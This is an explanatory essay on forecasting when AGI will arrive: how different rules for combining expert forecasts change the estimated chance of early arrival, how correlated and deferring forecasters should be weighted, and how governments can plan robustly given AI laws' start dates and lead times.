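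Forecasters may already have corrected for some of their past errors. LEAP's superforecasters now give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, about twice what superforecasters in 2022 gave for 2050, although the questions differ. Moving the panel's current dates by the full size of the old errors would therefore count some of the evidence twice. But the same panel's time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 were nearly met within three weeks, so the panellists had probably not corrected enough.

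### Questions for 2027 and 2028

The tournament's AGI question for 2030 will do little to separate the two groups unless Bostrom has declared AGI by then. The superforecasters put the chance that he won't have at 99% and the experts put it at 91%, so that result would favour the superforecasters only slightly. A declaration would be much stronger evidence, favouring the experts by 9 to 1.

A much better question is whether a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists by the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues think this is likely if nobody deliberately slows development. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post responding to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself by then. One of these forecasts will be mostly wrong unless companies slow down, in which case the first no longer applies. A company might also keep such a system to itself, so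 finding out may depend on a group like METR getting inside access again in early 2028.

The end of 2028 is a fairer test because it allows for ordinary delays. If there has been no slowdown and nothing is close to a SAR by then, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but someone whose median forecast is 2050 would expect it.

The rate at which Anthropic's models improve will give an earlier clue. On the index METR used, they gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If AI's help with research compounds, the yearly gain should climb well above 29 points in 2027. If the jump came from a new technique that works only once, the yearly gain should level off or fall back.

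In LEAP, the public's median forecast for when AI will succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks is 2037, much later than the superforecasters' 2028 and the experts' 2030. Even 2028 may prove too late. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported Kokotajlo's estimate that METR's horizons double every four months, and at that rate the three-hour horizon of May 2026 would reach eight hours by about the end of October. But METR may struggle to confirm this. Cotra pointed out a year ago that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon at 50% reliability, and a system that manages eight hours at 80% would probably have a 50% horizon longer than 24 hours.

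Benchmarks won't show whether Lifland or Erdil is right, so forecasters should also add questions about messy work. One is how much AI speeds up whole research projects, measured by a controlled trial rather than by asking staff. Another is what share of work tasks people do with AI's help, which Todd expects to reach 12% by 2027. Large effects on employment or GDP by 2028 would be strong evidence against the slow view, but small effects would be weaker evidence against the fast view, since a company could have a SAR long before most employers had changed anything.

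The Navier–Stokes question will take longer to settle than the headlines suggested. Under its rules, the Clay institute can't formally accept a solution before autumn 2028.

Whoever runs these tests should name a judge before anyone submits a forecast, preferably someone who won't be submitting one. Lifland decided how the 2025 survey's questions resolved and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

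## How the rule for combining forecasts changes the answer

Even when several forecasts describe the same event under the same conditions, a planner still has to combine them. The planner can average the probabilities, the odds or the dates, and this choice can triple the estimated chance of early arrival.

Three hypothetical forecasters, Dana, Emil and Farah, estimate the wait for the same AI milestone, with medians of 3, 12 and 24 years. Each forecast is lognormal, meaning that the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster therefore gives about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is within a factor of 2.7 of their median, which for Dana is roughly one to eight years. Dana gives a 61% chance of arrival within four years, Emil 14% and Farah 4%.

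| Rule | Chance within 4 years | Median wait | Chance of waiting over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (average the probabilities) | 26% | 10 years | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 17% | 9 years | 11% |
| Median of the probabilities | 14% | 12 years | 18% |
| Quantile averaging (average the dates) | 12% | 13 years | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 9% | 9 years | 4% |

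Across the combining rules, the longest median wait is about 40% longer than the shortest, but the highest chance of the milestone arriving within four years (26%) is almost three times the lowest (9%). To break even, work that helps only if the milestone arrives within four years needs just under three times the leverage of later-focused work at the highest chance, and about ten times at the lowest.

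The rules give such different probabilities for early arrival because only Dana thinks it is likely. Her probability of arrival is more than 180 times Farah's for the first year, 17 times for the first four years, and less than five times for the first ten. The group's estimate for early arrival therefore depends on how much the rule allows one high forecast to raise it. For arrival within one year, the linear pool gives 4.8% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.9%.

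The rules differ by almost as many percentage points at ten years, when their estimates range from 40% to 54%. But the linear pool rises by about three points a year around then, so a gap of that size moves the median by only a few years. The same gap matters much more when the probability is small.

### Averaging probabilities

The linear pool is a plain or weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

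Each p is one forecaster's probability for the same event and date, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, the example gives (61% + 14% + 4%) / 3, or about 26%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that a simple weighted average is the common choice.

Averaging suits forecasters with rival models of the world. If Dana's, Emil's and Farah's models each have a one-in-three chance of being right, the overall chance of AGI arriving is the average of their three forecasts. Averaging also ensures that a dissenting forecast still affects the result. Even if Emil and Farah both gave 0%, Dana's 61% would keep the average at about 20%.

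Disagreement between forecasters widens an equally weighted pool of their forecasts. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that the pool's variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. Someone who accepts Ord's case for a broad distribution should want this, because the distance between experts then counts as part of the uncertainty.

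The drawback is that averages of this kind end up too close to 50% even when every forecaster is well calibrated, according to a proof cited in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014).

### Averaging odds

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). The geometric mean of odds multiplies the forecasters' odds together, each raised to the power of its weight:

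O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and then P = O / (1 + O)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the log-odds. Dana's odds are 1.59, Emil's 0.157 and Farah's 0.038. Their product is about 0.0095, and its cube root, 0.21, is the pooled odds. The pooled probability is therefore 0.21 / 1.21, or 17%.

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds want the combined forecast to respond to changes in small probabilities. In an example from Adamczewski, one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%. If the second lowers their estimate to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the linear pool only falls from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

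The rule also gives the same answer whether a planner pools the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose a report comes out that is four times as likely to appear if the milestone will arrive within four years as if it won't. Dana, Emil and Farah each multiply their odds by four, which raises their probabilities to 86%, 39% and 13%. The geometric mean of their odds then gives 46%, and a planner who pooled first and updated afterwards would also get 46%. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian, and Cooke cites Genest and Zidek's 1986 review of pooling methods for it.

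A linear pool gives different results depending on whether the averaging comes before or after the update. Averaging the three updated forecasts gives 46%, but updating the pooled 26% gives 59%. If the forecasters have rival models, 59% is correct, because the report is also evidence about whose model is right. Dana's model made the report more likely than the others did, so her weight should rise from 33% to 53%. A planner who averages the updated forecasts with the old weights, as many probably did in November 2026, will react too little to the evidence.

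But the geometric mean lets one forecaster who is nearly certain largely override the others. If Farah lowered her 4% to one in a million, the linear pool would fall only from 26% to 25%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 17% to 0.6%. That drop makes sense if Farah has strong evidence that the other two lack, but if she is just overconfident, her mistake alone would lead the planner to ignore early arrival.

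The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers an outsider who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. It argues for averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%, and calls the geometric mean of 3.2% a bad answer. This seems right for that outsider, because if each expert is equally likely to be the one to listen to, the chance of the event is the plain average. The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts have considered each other's reasons and every number deserves to be taken at face value.

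### Taking the median or averaging the dates

The median of the probabilities is the middle answer at each date. It limits the influence of anyone with an extreme view, and taking the middle year for each probability gives the same curve. With three forecasters whose curves never cross, the median is the middle curve, so in the example it is Emil's forecast, no matter how far away Dana's is.

According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, the median is better calibrated than the average if the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. AI forecasters probably meet neither condition. The median is also unstable when opinion splits into two camps of about the same size, because a few people changing sides can move it from one camp to the other. Adamczewski found a split in AI Impacts' 2023 data on full automation of labour (FAOL), where the probabilities for 2080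 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%.

Quantile averaging works on dates. For each probability q, it averages the times at which the forecasters reach q:

T(q) = w₁T₁(q) + w₂T₂(q) + … + wₙTₙ(q)

Averaging quantiles gives a pooled median of 13 years, the average of the individual medians of 3, 12 and 24 years. The same calculation at other probabilities gives the rest of the curve. Anyone who reads that experts expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and concludes "about 2040" has used this method.

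Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give distributions with the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower one. In the example, both have a mean wait of about 21 years. They also compared the two methods on professional economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, and averaging quantiles did better.

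Cooke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields, including some whose true values the organisers knew. He tested whether the true values fell where each combined forecast implied they should. At the usual 5% significance level, quantile averaging failed in 28 studies, including 15 where it failed even at the 0.1% level, while the equally weighted linear pool failed in two. The average of the experts' medians typically missed the true value by 63%, compared with 43% for the linear pool's central estimate.

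AI timelines look more like Cooke's cases than the economists'. Economists who forecast next year's inflation mostly study the same data and make similar forecasts, so their differences may be mostly noise, which averaging removes. In both of the studies that Cooke plots in detail, some experts' ranges did not overlap. This can be a problem because, as he shows, the width of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the forecasters are. For the official whose advisers are split between 2028 and 2050, the rule gives a narrow forecast around 2039.

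Averaging dates also works poorly when some forecasts are very long. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for when there would be a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 50 years away, but Adamczewski reports that the mean was about 457,000 years. A forecaster who sees more than a 10% chance that AGI never arrives has no 90% date to average. Averaging dates is therefore suitable only for forecasters who share a model and differ in small details, such as two analysts extending the same trend.

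Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. If experts have described how widely a pollutant will have spread 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, averaging their quantiles gives a sensible forecast for 15 kilometres. Similarly, if one expert has given dates for AI that can do 80% of jobs and AI that can do all of them, quantile averaging could be used to estimate that expert's date for 90%.

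### Extremising a pooled probability

Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1, which is the same as raising the odds to that power. In the example, raising the pooled odds of 0.21 to the power of 1.5 gives about 0.097, so the probability falls from 17% to 9%. The median wait stays the same because a probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

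Satopää and colleagues explain the reason with two coins in a basket, one fair and one with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined forecast should still be 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the combined forecast should be 4/5. Their reports are identical in both cases, so combining them correctly requires knowing whether they saw the same flip.

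Averaging 2/3 and 2/3 always gives 2/3, whichever of the averaging rules a planner uses. Extremising allows for separate evidence. In a model where n forecasters each share a proportion λ of their information with every other, Satopää and colleagues find that the right factor centres on

n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

multiplied by a second term that is never below 1. Forecasters who share everything need no extremising. Three who share half of their information need a factor of at least 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5, the factor in the table, though the model measures probability on a slightly different scale from log-odds.

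There is good evidence that extremising helps with forecasts of ordinary world events. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues used forecasts by more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events, and their extremising formula beat several widely used rules. The benefit depends on who is forecasting. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, because the team has already shared most of what its members know. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) reports that forecasts from widely different sources need much more.

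For AI timelines, it isn't clear which way to adjust the combined probability. Moving it away from 50% makes sense only if the forecasters would have started at 50% without any evidence. Satopää and colleagues assume this and leave other starting points to later work, but few people would start at 50% for AGI within four years.

Suppose Dana, Emil and Farah would each have started at 5%. Their pooled forecast of 17% then means that their evidence, on balance, favours early arrival. If some of that evidence is not shared, the combined figure should be *higher* than 17%. Multiplying the log-odds distance from 5% to 17% by the same factor of 1.5 gives 30%. The same forecasts and factor therefore give 9% or 30%, depending on the starting point. Until forecasters agree on a starting point, extremising is better as a check than as the source of a headline number.

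### When forecasters share their errors

People who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion often adds less than it seems to. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation r, then n forecasters are worth

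n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Twenty forecasters whose errors are correlated at 0.5 are worth 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each forecaster's error has variance s², the average of m independent forecasts has variance s²/m. With correlation r between every pair, the average of n forecasts has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number. It cannot exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of forecasts reduces the variance no more than averaging two independent ones.

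| Forecasters | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,580 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The first row roughly matches the half-dozen prominent people who had short timelines in November 2026. A correlation of 0.8 seems plausible for them because they relied heavily on METR's report. The last row has as many forecasters as AI Impacts' latest survey. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty respondents would provide nearly all the value of the full survey.

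Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* also says that consulting many experts often isn't worth it, but adds that how much experts agree varies greatly by field.

Nobody can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors on AGI dates before AGI arrives, but short-run forecasts provide some evidence. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to all four of the AI results that later came about, so their errors were mostly in the same direction. This suggests a high correlation even between groups with different training.

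*Combining Overlapping Information* covers correlation caused by shared evidence. Forecasts can also be correlated because forecasters defer to one another. Suppose three people forecast independently, and one puts the chance of AGI within five years at 50% while the other two each put it at 10%. The linear pool is 23%. If the other two then read the first forecast and give it half the weight in their own, they each report 30%. The pool rises to 37%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI, because the first forecaster's opinion now makes up two-thirds of the result instead of one-third.

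Both may have been right to defer, but averaging forecasts that already reflect one another is a mistake. A planner can ask people for the number they would give without deferring to anyone, which is what Greenblatt usually gives, and pool those numbers. If someone mostly defers, as Alexander does to the AI Futures Project, the planner can leave that person's date out without losing much.

### Weighting groups and track records

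Correlation is also a reason to weight groups before individuals. If a planner pooled 1,580 survey respondents and six specialists with equal weights, the specialists would have 0.4% of the weight. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 among the respondents and 0.8 among the specialists, the groups' effective numbers are about 2 and 1.2. Weighting the groups by those numbers gives the specialists 1.2 / 3.2, or 38%. This assumes that the average member of each group is equally good at forecasting and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. Neither assumption is quite true, but 38% is still easier to defend than 0.4%.

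The same problem can arise within a survey. Grace and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,714 researchers answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). When Adamczewski combined the questions, he resampled the FAOL answers so that each question counted equally. Otherwise the result would have depended on how many people were shown each question.

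Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts give a range for each question, and the method scores them on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the true values fit their ranges, and informativeness, meaning how narrow the ranges are. Experts who do well on both get more weight. In the 49 studies, only 140 of the 530 experts passed the accuracy test at the 5% level, so equal weighting gave a lot of weight to people whose ranges were wrong.

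Cooke's performance-weighted pools had the best combined score in 40 of the studies, compared with five for equal weights and four for quantile averaging. This comparison favors performance weights because it scored them on the same questions used to set them. Cooke acknowledges this and refers readers to separate studies that test the weights on new questions.

For AI, the calibration questions would have to be short-run ones on topics such as benchmarks and revenue. Accuracy on these has so far shown no clear link to people's AGI dates, so a planner should keep differences in weight modest. Even modest differences change the answer. Giving Dana twice the weight of each of the other two raises the linear pool's four-year probability from 26% to 35%, while giving Farah double weight lowers it to 21%. With the geometric mean of odds, the same two weightings give 26% and 12%.

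### What AI Impacts and Epoch AI did

For its 2023 forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts used a linear pool, averaging the respondents' fitted curves with equal weight. The pooled curve gave a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110.

Adamczewski, who used the median and combined the answers about tasks and occupations, got 2048, 2073 and 2103. His 20% date was 17 years later than AI Impacts', and his 80% date was seven years earlier. Combining the two questions explains part of the difference, but he found the same pattern when he analysed each question alone. The median gives less chance of very early and very late arrival than the mean. A reader who cares about the next five years will therefore find AI Impacts' version more alarming, although both use the same answers.

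Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He could not use the geometric mean of odds because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, and one such answer forces the combined forecast to that extreme. When he capped the answers, he found that AI Impacts' plain average roughly matched the geometric mean of odds with answers capped at 10% and 90%. He considers that a very severe cap, especially since half of the survey's respondents were asked for the dates by which they put the probability at 10% and 90%.

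Epoch AI used two rules to combine forecasts in its 2023 review. Eight staff members weighted five quantitative models by how likely each model's assumptions were to be right, and five judgement-based forecasts by how well calibrated they thought each source was. Epoch AI averaged these weights across staff, then combined the models with a linear pool, treating them as competing accounts of the world. It combined the judgement-based forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had presumably taken all the available evidence into account.

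| Chance of AGI or transformative AI | Models, linear pool | Judgements, geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2025 |
| 50% | 2089 | 2045 |
| 90% | 3022 | 2107 |

The 44-year gap between the medians comes from differences between the forecasts as well as between the rules. Cotra's model, which had half the weight among the models, gave a median of 2052. The linear pool's median was 37 years later because some of the other models gave most of their probability to dates after 2100. Epoch AI warned that its results for models depended heavily on the weights, and even more on the choice of rule. The judgement-based forecasts were closer together, so the rule mattered less for them.

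The review also shows how far a group's weight can differ from its size. The 738 researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey got 8% of the weight among the judgements, while Samotsvety, a team of eight forecasters with strong records in competitions, got 40%. Even within one organisation, one staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 14% and another gave it 83%.

Epoch AI was wise not to merge its pools of model-based and judgement-based forecasts, because merging them would have counted Cotra's work at least twice. Her personal forecast, which had 17% of the weight in the judgement pool, came from an updated version of her model, and other forecasters may have drawn on the model too.

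### A procedure for planners

A planner can do all of this in a spreadsheet:

1. Convert every forecast to the same milestone and conditions, and write down a probability for each period that matters to the decision.
2. Group the forecasts by the evidence and models they rely on, and drop any that mostly repeat another.
3. Weight the groups, then the people within each group. Keep any bonus for accuracy small, and record the reasons before calculating the result.
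4. Pool with two rules, normally the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds. Before using the second, ask anyone who answered 0% or 100% for a number they would bet on.
5. Report both results, and repeat the calculation with different weights.

With real forecasts, the weight each one gets can matter more than the rule for combining them. For example, the AI Futures Project's November forecast implies about a 35% chance that AGI, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defines it, will arrive by the end of 2032. That figure allows for a slowdown and for delays in release and recognition. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance by 2039, which suggests very roughly 10% by 2032.

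| Weights | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters to LEAP | 16% | 14% |
| Equal | 23% | 20% |
| Three-quarters to the AI Futures Project | 29% | 27% |

Here, changing the rule moves the answer by only two or three points, while changing the weights nearly doubles it. A planner with these numbers should spend more time deciding how much to trust each group than comparing formulas.

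For a nearer date, the linear pool gives the higher probability. After the same allowance for a slowdown, the AI Futures Project's range implies about a 35% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) before 2028. A sceptic might say 2%. With equal weights, the linear pool of these two forecasts is 18.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 9.5%. A planner who doesn't know which forecaster has the better model of AI progress should use the higher figure. One who thinks both have weighed the same evidence carefully can use the lower. The choice doesn't matter if the planner would make the same decision at either figure.

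## Plans that hold up whether AGI comes early or late

Planners can sometimes choose well without first agreeing on how likely each AGI timeline is. They look for plans that work tolerably well whether AGI arrives in 2028 or in 2050, and they consider probabilities late in the process or not at all.

In April 2026, RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, recommended this kind of planning in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely it is. RAND recommended that officials treat early AGI the same way, as one of several plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation.

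The review has no new data, so its advice on planning is only as strong as its arguments. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directing them checked the facts and citations.

### Comparing plans by regret

Suppose a ministry could spend its whole budget on emergency measures that would work within a year, spend it all on a research institute, or split the money between the two. Officials score each plan from 0 to 100 by how well the country would cope if AGI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2050. The scores are invented.

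| Plan | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Research institute | 10 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| Split budget | 45 | 60 | 70 | 20 |

A plan's regret for a given date is the gap between its score and the best score any plan gets for that date. If AGI arrives in 2028, the best score is 60, so the institute has a regret of 50 and the split budget has a regret of 15. If it arrives in 2050, the best score is 90, so the emergency measures have a regret of 60 and the split budget has a regret of 20. The minimax regret rule doesn't require a probability for either date. It picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is the split budget.

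Comparing regrets also keeps one grim scenario from determining the choice of plan. If every plan did about equally badly when AGI arrived in 2028, that date would add little regret to any of them.

Robust decision making, a method that RAND helped to develop, applies similar thinking to far more scenarios:

1. List the goals, the possible plans and the things nobody can predict, such as the arrival date and how fast AI improves afterwards.
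2. Use a computer model to score every plan in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those unknowns.
3. Find out what the combinations in which a plan fails have in common.
4. Change the plan to fix the failure, and test it again.
5. Work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be for a different plan to be better.

In the ministry's case, the split budget loses most when AGI arrives in 2050, because half the money went to emergency measures that the country didn't need for decades. Officials might fix this by finishing the emergency measures first and then moving the money to the institute. The scores are the weak point. Engineers can model how a reservoir performs in a drought, but nobody has a comparable model of how a law or an institute would change the arrival of AGI.

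### Do the scenarios hide probabilities?

One objection is that choosing the scenarios involves judgments of probability that nobody has to defend. If the ministry dropped 2028 from its list, the institute would have zero regret and would be chosen. Whoever draws up the list can therefore decide the result. RAND's requirement that a scenario be "plausible" doesn't solve this, because someone who gives AGI by 2028 a 1% chance and someone who gives it 40% will disagree about whether that scenario is plausible.

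Minimax regret also gives a regret of 50 the same weight however unlikely the date is. Suppose the officials give 2028 a probability *p* and divide the rest equally between 2035 and 2050. The institute's expected score is then 10*p* + 80(1 − *p*), and the split budget's is 45*p* + 65(1 − *p*). The institute scores higher when *p* is below 30%. Ord gives transformative AI about a 10% chance of arriving within three years. At 10%, the institute would score 73 and the split budget 63, so by his forecast the officials would choose the worse plan if they followed the minimax rule.

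But the officials don't have to agree on an exact probability. By the same calculation, the split budget is the best plan for any *p* between 30% and 67%, so someone who believes 35% and someone who believes 60% can both support it. The last step of robust decision making produces thresholds like these. It still uses probabilities, but openly, and officials only have to say which side of 30% they are on. This is a good defense of robust decision making, but a weaker one of plain minimax regret, which doesn't include that step.

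This doesn't help when forecasts disagree too widely. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only a few percent for AGI by then. Those figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a ministry with these options would still have to decide which forecast to trust.

Officials may also judge the plans unfairly, because everyone will see the failure if AGI arrives and a country is unprepared, while the harms of preparing too much are easy to miss. RAND's review lists several of these harms: rules that only large companies can afford to follow, barriers to open-source development, limits on using AI for defence, and research that nobody starts. It also warns that the possibility of a catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if people push the argument far enough.

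The review favours measures that are valuable in every scenario, such as having government staff who can evaluate AI systems. But it acknowledges that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready before AGI arrives.

### When the date matters

A timeline forecast matters much more for a measure that takes eight years than for one that takes a month. The table gives the chance that measures with different lead times will be ready before AGI arrives, using the forecasts of Dana, Emil and Farah, the three invented forecasters whose median waits for AGI are 3, 12 and 24 years.

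| Forecast used | 1-year measure | 4-year measure | 8-year measure | Value the 8-year measure needs, relative to the 4-year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 95% | 74% | 56% | 1.31 times |
| Geometric mean of odds | 99% | 83% | 57% | 1.45 times |
| Quantile averaging | 99% | 88% | 69% | 1.28 times |
| Dana alone | 86% | 39% | 16% | 2.4 times |
| Emil alone | 99% | 86% | 66% | 1.31 times |
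| Farah alone | Over 99% | 96% | 86% | 1.1 times |

The last column divides the four-year measure's chance of being ready by the eight-year measure's. If a late measure is worth nothing, an eight-year measure that would do 1.5 times as much good as the four-year one should come first under all three pooling rules, and also for anyone who trusts only Emil or Farah. Someone who trusts only Dana should start with the four-year measure.

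The required value ranges from 1.28 to 1.45 across pooling rules and from 1.1 to 2.4 across forecasters, so the choice of forecaster matters more here. The pooling rule matters less than it did for the chance of early arrival because being ready is the more likely outcome. The linear pool gives a 26% chance of arrival within four years, more than double the 12% from quantile averaging, but the corresponding chances of being ready, 74% and 88%, are fairly close.

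The required value also rises if preparation does more good when AGI arrives early. If preparation does twice as much good for an arrival between years four and eight as for a later one, the linear pool's required value rises from 1.31 to 1.63.

A planner can also try to shorten the lead time. Cutting a three-year measure to two years raises its chance of being ready from 80% to 87% on the linear pool, and from 50% to 66% on Dana's forecast. California recently tried this. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Nine days later, he ordered officials to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early.

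### Legal start dates and the forecasts

Recent AI laws show how long measures take to come into effect. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates companies that train the most powerful models, has one of the shorter lead times. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. From 1 January 2027, companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

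Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* confirms that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law requires independent audits of the largest developers. Auditors need a period of compliance to examine, so their first findings probably won't appear before 2028.

The European Union, by contrast, chose fixed dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't set up. The duties will start on the new dates whether or not the standards are ready. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gave the same dates on 3 December.

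| Measure | Approved | Starts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: incident reports and safety frameworks | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | On schedule |
| Illinois: incident reports and independent audits | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | On schedule; audit findings will come later |
| EU: high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2024 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed in July 2026 |
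| EU: high-risk products, such as medical devices | 2024 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed in July 2026 |
| California: compulsory registration of AI auditors | September 2026 | 1 January 2029 | Governor has brought some related deadlines forward |

The AI Futures Project's forecast gives TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before either set of EU duties applies. LEAP's experts would consider both dates comfortably early. But comparing the dates with AGI forecasts is of little use without considering what the duties cover. Most of them concern AI that screens job applicants, sets insurance prices or runs inside a product. The delay matters to people applying for jobs in 2027, but earlier dates would have done little about a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that a company keeps in its own laboratory.

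The RAISE Act comes closer to addressing that problem. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and that current guidance requires them quarterly. If a SAR arrives in 2027, New York officials may learn about the risks from one of these summaries before the public has heard of the system. But three months is a long gap between reports if AI is by then speeding up its own development.

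A law's start date may change before it arrives. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the state replaced it in May with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027, and a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from beginning enforcement. Companies that wrote impact assessments for the original law were preparing for requirements that will never take effect.

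Congress could also change the American dates. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to let stricter state laws stand.

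*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia objecting to the bill's three-year limit on state rules: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The chance of AGI arriving during those three years is 50% on Dana's forecast and 20% on the linear pool.

A planner should therefore multiply the chance that a measure will be ready by the chance that it survives politically. If the four-year measure has a 74% chance of being ready before AGI and a 70% chance of surviving, it has only about a 52% chance of helping, assuming the two are independent.

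Voluntary commitments can start much sooner. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* describes President Trump's accord with six technology companies, under which the companies are asked to monitor their own systems and hire outside auditors. They face no legal penalty for breaking it, so planners who count it as an early measure should give it much less weight than a binding law.

### Preparing now and deciding later

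Some measures are too costly or unpopular to adopt while AGI may be decades away. A government can prepare them and name in advance the evidence that would make it reconsider:

1. Do the slow work now, such as drafting the law, reserving money and training a few staff.
2. Choose a sign that AGI is getting closer, and name the person or body who will measure it.
3. Set the level that starts a review, and a deadline for the decision that follows.
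4. Write down what would reverse the decision.

Doing the slow work in advance reduces the warning a government needs. If a measure takes four years and three of them are preparation, a government that has finished preparing needs one year of warning instead of four. The sign it waits for still has to come early enough. If TED-AI followed a SAR within months, a government that waited for a SAR would not have time to finish a measure that needs another year.

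Earlier signs give more false alarms. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within two years, and a sign such as faster AI research appears 80% of the time if AGI is that close and 20% of the time if it isn't. After the sign appears, the chance that AGI arrives within two years is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. More than two-thirds of such alarms would be false, so the first response should require few resources and be easy to undo.

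RAND's review suggests two signs that should make governments rethink plans based on AGI arriving late. One is AI that can independently finish software projects lasting several weeks, and the other is AI that has largely automated more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first but need AI companies' help with the second, and the review recommends that AI developers agree on a standard way to measure this automation.

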